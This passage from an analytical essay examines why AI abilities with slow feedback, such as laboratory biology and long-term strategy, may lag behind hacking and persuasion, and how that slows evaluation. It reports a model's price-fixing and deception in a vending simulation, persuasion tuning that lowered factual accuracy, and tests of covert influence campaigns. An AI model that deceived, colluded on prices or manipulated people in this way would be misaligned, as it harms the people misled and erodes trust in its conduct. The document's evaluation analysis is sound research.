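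Those weaknesses were a shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgment, overconfidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 offered optimistic plans, dismissed practical obstacles until challenged, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. This is what we would expect from a system that has read about many experiments and run few. An unrealistic plan reads as well as a realistic one, and its flaws appear only weeks later in the lab. But Epoch AI's graders saw similar faults in research that models did entirely on computers, so slow laboratory feedback can't be the whole cause.

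The November results for Claude Mythos 5.2 show the same split between time saved and feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write research plans with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the plans would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

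### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories could make biological feedback much easier to get. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) described a laboratory the company had set up with the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed experiments, and machines mixed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the results. GPT-5 then analysed the measurements and designed the next batch.

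The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins with the contents of cells instead of living cells. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, with little human help. It cut the cost of a standard test protein to $422 a gram. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, that was 40% below the previous best, which implies a previous cost of about $700 a gram. Protein per litre rose by 27%.

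The 40% saving is in the cost of the protein, not the cost of each experiment. A laboratory could find an equally good recipe by running more tests, even if each test cost as much as before. It remains unclear how much automation reduced the cost of an experiment.

In the cost model, a laboratory like this increases *P*, the number of attempts run in parallel, and removes some of the labour from *c*, the cost of each attempt. It does little to reduce *t*, the time each attempt takes, because a reaction takes as long in a robot's tray as in a person's. If each round took a day, 1,000 successive rounds would still take nearly three years.

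The task was also unusually convenient. The test protein glows, so a sensor can grade each attempt by its brightness, and no cells have to be kept alive. Experiments on living organisms usually take longer and give messier results. The project is good evidence that some laboratory feedback has become plentiful, but it provides little evidence about the slower kinds.

### Persuasion: feedback in minutes

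Persuasion gives slower feedback than hacking but faster feedback than laboratory work. No program can check whether an argument has changed someone's mind, but a researcher can ask the person, and can pay thousands of people to talk to a model on the same day.

The answers are noisy. Suppose people's ratings on a 100-point scale typically vary by 20 points around the average. If *n* people talk to each of two models, the typical error in the measured difference is 20 × √(2/*n*). Each model needs 3,200 people for a true difference of 1 point to be twice that error. At nine minutes each, the 6,400 conversations take 960 hours and cost about $19,000 at $20 an hour. An AI company can easily afford that, but it is a lot to spend on one comparison.

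Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected this kind of feedback on a large scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement before and after. The researchers also used the ratings to make models more persuasive:

1. They took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone.
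2. They trained a second model to predict from these how much a conversation would shift a person's opinion.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn.
4. The second model picked the reply that it expected to be most persuasive.

The second model is a reward model, like those used to train chatbots. Its training conversations, at nine minutes each, add up to about 8,400 hours of people's time, or $170,000 at the same wage.

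The method added 2.3 percentage points to the average change of opinion produced by open models. It raised the smallest open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. The paper's headline figure of "as much as 51%" is the largest gain rather than a typical one. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this made no significant difference. Feedback on what worked therefore helped more than examples of successful persuasion, as expected if the feedback explanation is right.

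The share of accurate claims was also 2.2 percentage points lower in the selected replies. The method rewarded changes of opinion but did not reward accuracy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which analysed 18,978 written conversations. In the first experiment, models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, models and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

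Most of the models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a general-purpose model working from a prompt to human length and speed, it still did exactly as well as debaters who had spent a further eight hours studying how the AI argued.

These dates don't fit the prediction well. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, so most of the conversations about opinions took place in late 2025. Models were therefore beating expert persuaders before any model had taken over AISI's hardest practice network. Tests of changed opinions and tests of hacking use different standards, but persuasion clearly didn't arrive long after hacking. Models had probably learned most of what they needed from text and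 from general training as chatbots.

A narrower prediction still stands, that lasting influence should come later than quick changes of opinion. A developer can measure a quick change within minutes but has to wait months to see whether it lasts. The follow-up found that the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But the human persuaders' effect on opinions had faded at least as much, from 7.3 points to 0.4. So the models were no worse than people at lasting persuasion, and the fading may reflect how little one conversation can do.

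### Long-term strategy: few graded examples

Running an organisation for a decade, or gradually gaining influence over one, has the slowest feedback. To compare two ways of running a company as precisely as the two ways of playing backgammon earlier, a developer would need 1,600 companies. If each trial lasted five years, the developer would wait five years to answer one question about strategy.

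Thousands of companies, parties and governments have succeeded or failed, but their histories are hard to learn from because each faced different conditions, and no record shows what would have happened if its leaders had chosen differently. Leaders also make many important decisions in private. Those who succeed write more memoirs than those who fail, so a reader may overestimate how often boldness works. People who gain influence secretly leave the fewest records, because the most successful of them are never discovered.

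Simulators can provide some of the missing fast feedback. Vending-Bench 2 tests long-term planning with a simulated vending machine business. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) notes that this model earned $8,017 on it, up from a previous best of $5,478, and links its efforts to win to price-fixing and deception. A simulator that counts only money will reward price-fixing, which in a real market can lead to prosecution years later.

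Anthropic also scores how well its models plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Such scores are useful for comparing models, but their accuracy depends on whether the simulated public behaves like a real one, and checking that would require a real campaign.

### How transfer could defeat the prediction

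No human leader has practised thousands of ten-year plans either. People prepare for long responsibilities by handling shorter ones and by reading and hearing about what others did. If that is enough for people, it might be enough for a model, which has been trained on far more text than anyone could read and can practise short tasks far more often.

On this view, a five-year project is mostly a long series of ordinary tasks, such as setting goals, keeping notes, noticing problems and changing course. An AI model can practise all of these on software projects that last a few hours or days. In the economic model of Farboodi and colleagues, a large enough share of useful data from short tasks could make up for having almost none from long ones.

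Expert-level persuasion from general-purpose models is the best evidence for transfer among the three cases. There is also some evidence of transfer to longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models was larger on longer and more complex tasks. The source is a product announcement, and the tasks were nowhere near years long, but this is what we would see if practice on short tasks carried over to longer ones.

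Transfer is less likely to help where a long project involves something that never happens in short ones. Suppose a factory manager saves $1 million a year by skipping maintenance. After four years, a machine breaks down and repairs cost $10 million. The manager's decision looks like a $1 million gain after one year, but it has lost $6 million by the time the machine is repaired. A model that practised only on one-year simulations would learn to skip maintenance, which would make it worse at the long task, and more practice would strengthen the habit.

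A model might avoid this mistake because it has read about factories that broke down, but it is unclear whether such knowledge would outweigh a habit that training had rewarded. A developer could study this on a smaller scale by training a model on tasks that last up to a day and testing it on month-long tasks, some with consequences that appear only in the final week. If the model did equally well on month-long tasks with and without late consequences, slow feedback would be much less of a barrier than the table of waiting times suggests.

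Working with people is another way around the barrier of slow feedback. A model that knows a lot of biology but has no laboratory experience could still be dangerous if a trained team used it. The team could cause harm once the model can supply whatever the team lacks, which may be the part of the work with the fastest feedback.

### Slow to learn and slow to test

Testing an ability takes the same kind of experiment as practising it. A developer can measure a new model's hacking ability in a day or two, but to measure how well the model helps beginners in a laboratory, someone has to recruit beginners and wait for their cell cultures to grow.

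The biology trial began in June 2025, and its results came out nearly eight months later, in February 2026. At the rate AISI measured for hacking, models' time horizons would more than triple in that time. Biological skill may grow more slowly, but by February the companies had replaced the models in the trial. A finding that a model gives little help therefore goes out of date quickly.

The delay also distorts the evidence on which abilities arrived first, because that evidence relies on the dates of first public demonstrations. If models gained two abilities on the same day, but one took an afternoon to demonstrate and the other took a year, the second would appear to have arrived about a year later. Some of the apparent lag in slow-feedback abilities may just be the time it takes to test them.

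Developers use quicker substitutes, but these can miss what matters. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA designs because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work in a living system. For its higher threshold, it relies heavily on experts who question the model and grade written plans, as an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, also points out. Anthropic may skip the most demanding studies, such as trials with beginners, for models it doesn't think advance the frontier. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's November judgment but doubted that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

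Long-term strategy is harder still to test in time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and evaluated it on five tasks, mainly long, difficult ones in AI research. An evaluation that short cannot show whether a three-year plan would succeed. A three-year test would be possible, but the developer would probably replace the model several times before the test ended.

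One response is to take precautions before the evidence is complete, as Anthropic did with its lower biology threshold. But Anthropic's safeguards also restrict legitimate users in some biology research that has both beneficial and harmful uses, and its models may not yet have the ability the safeguards are meant to guard against.
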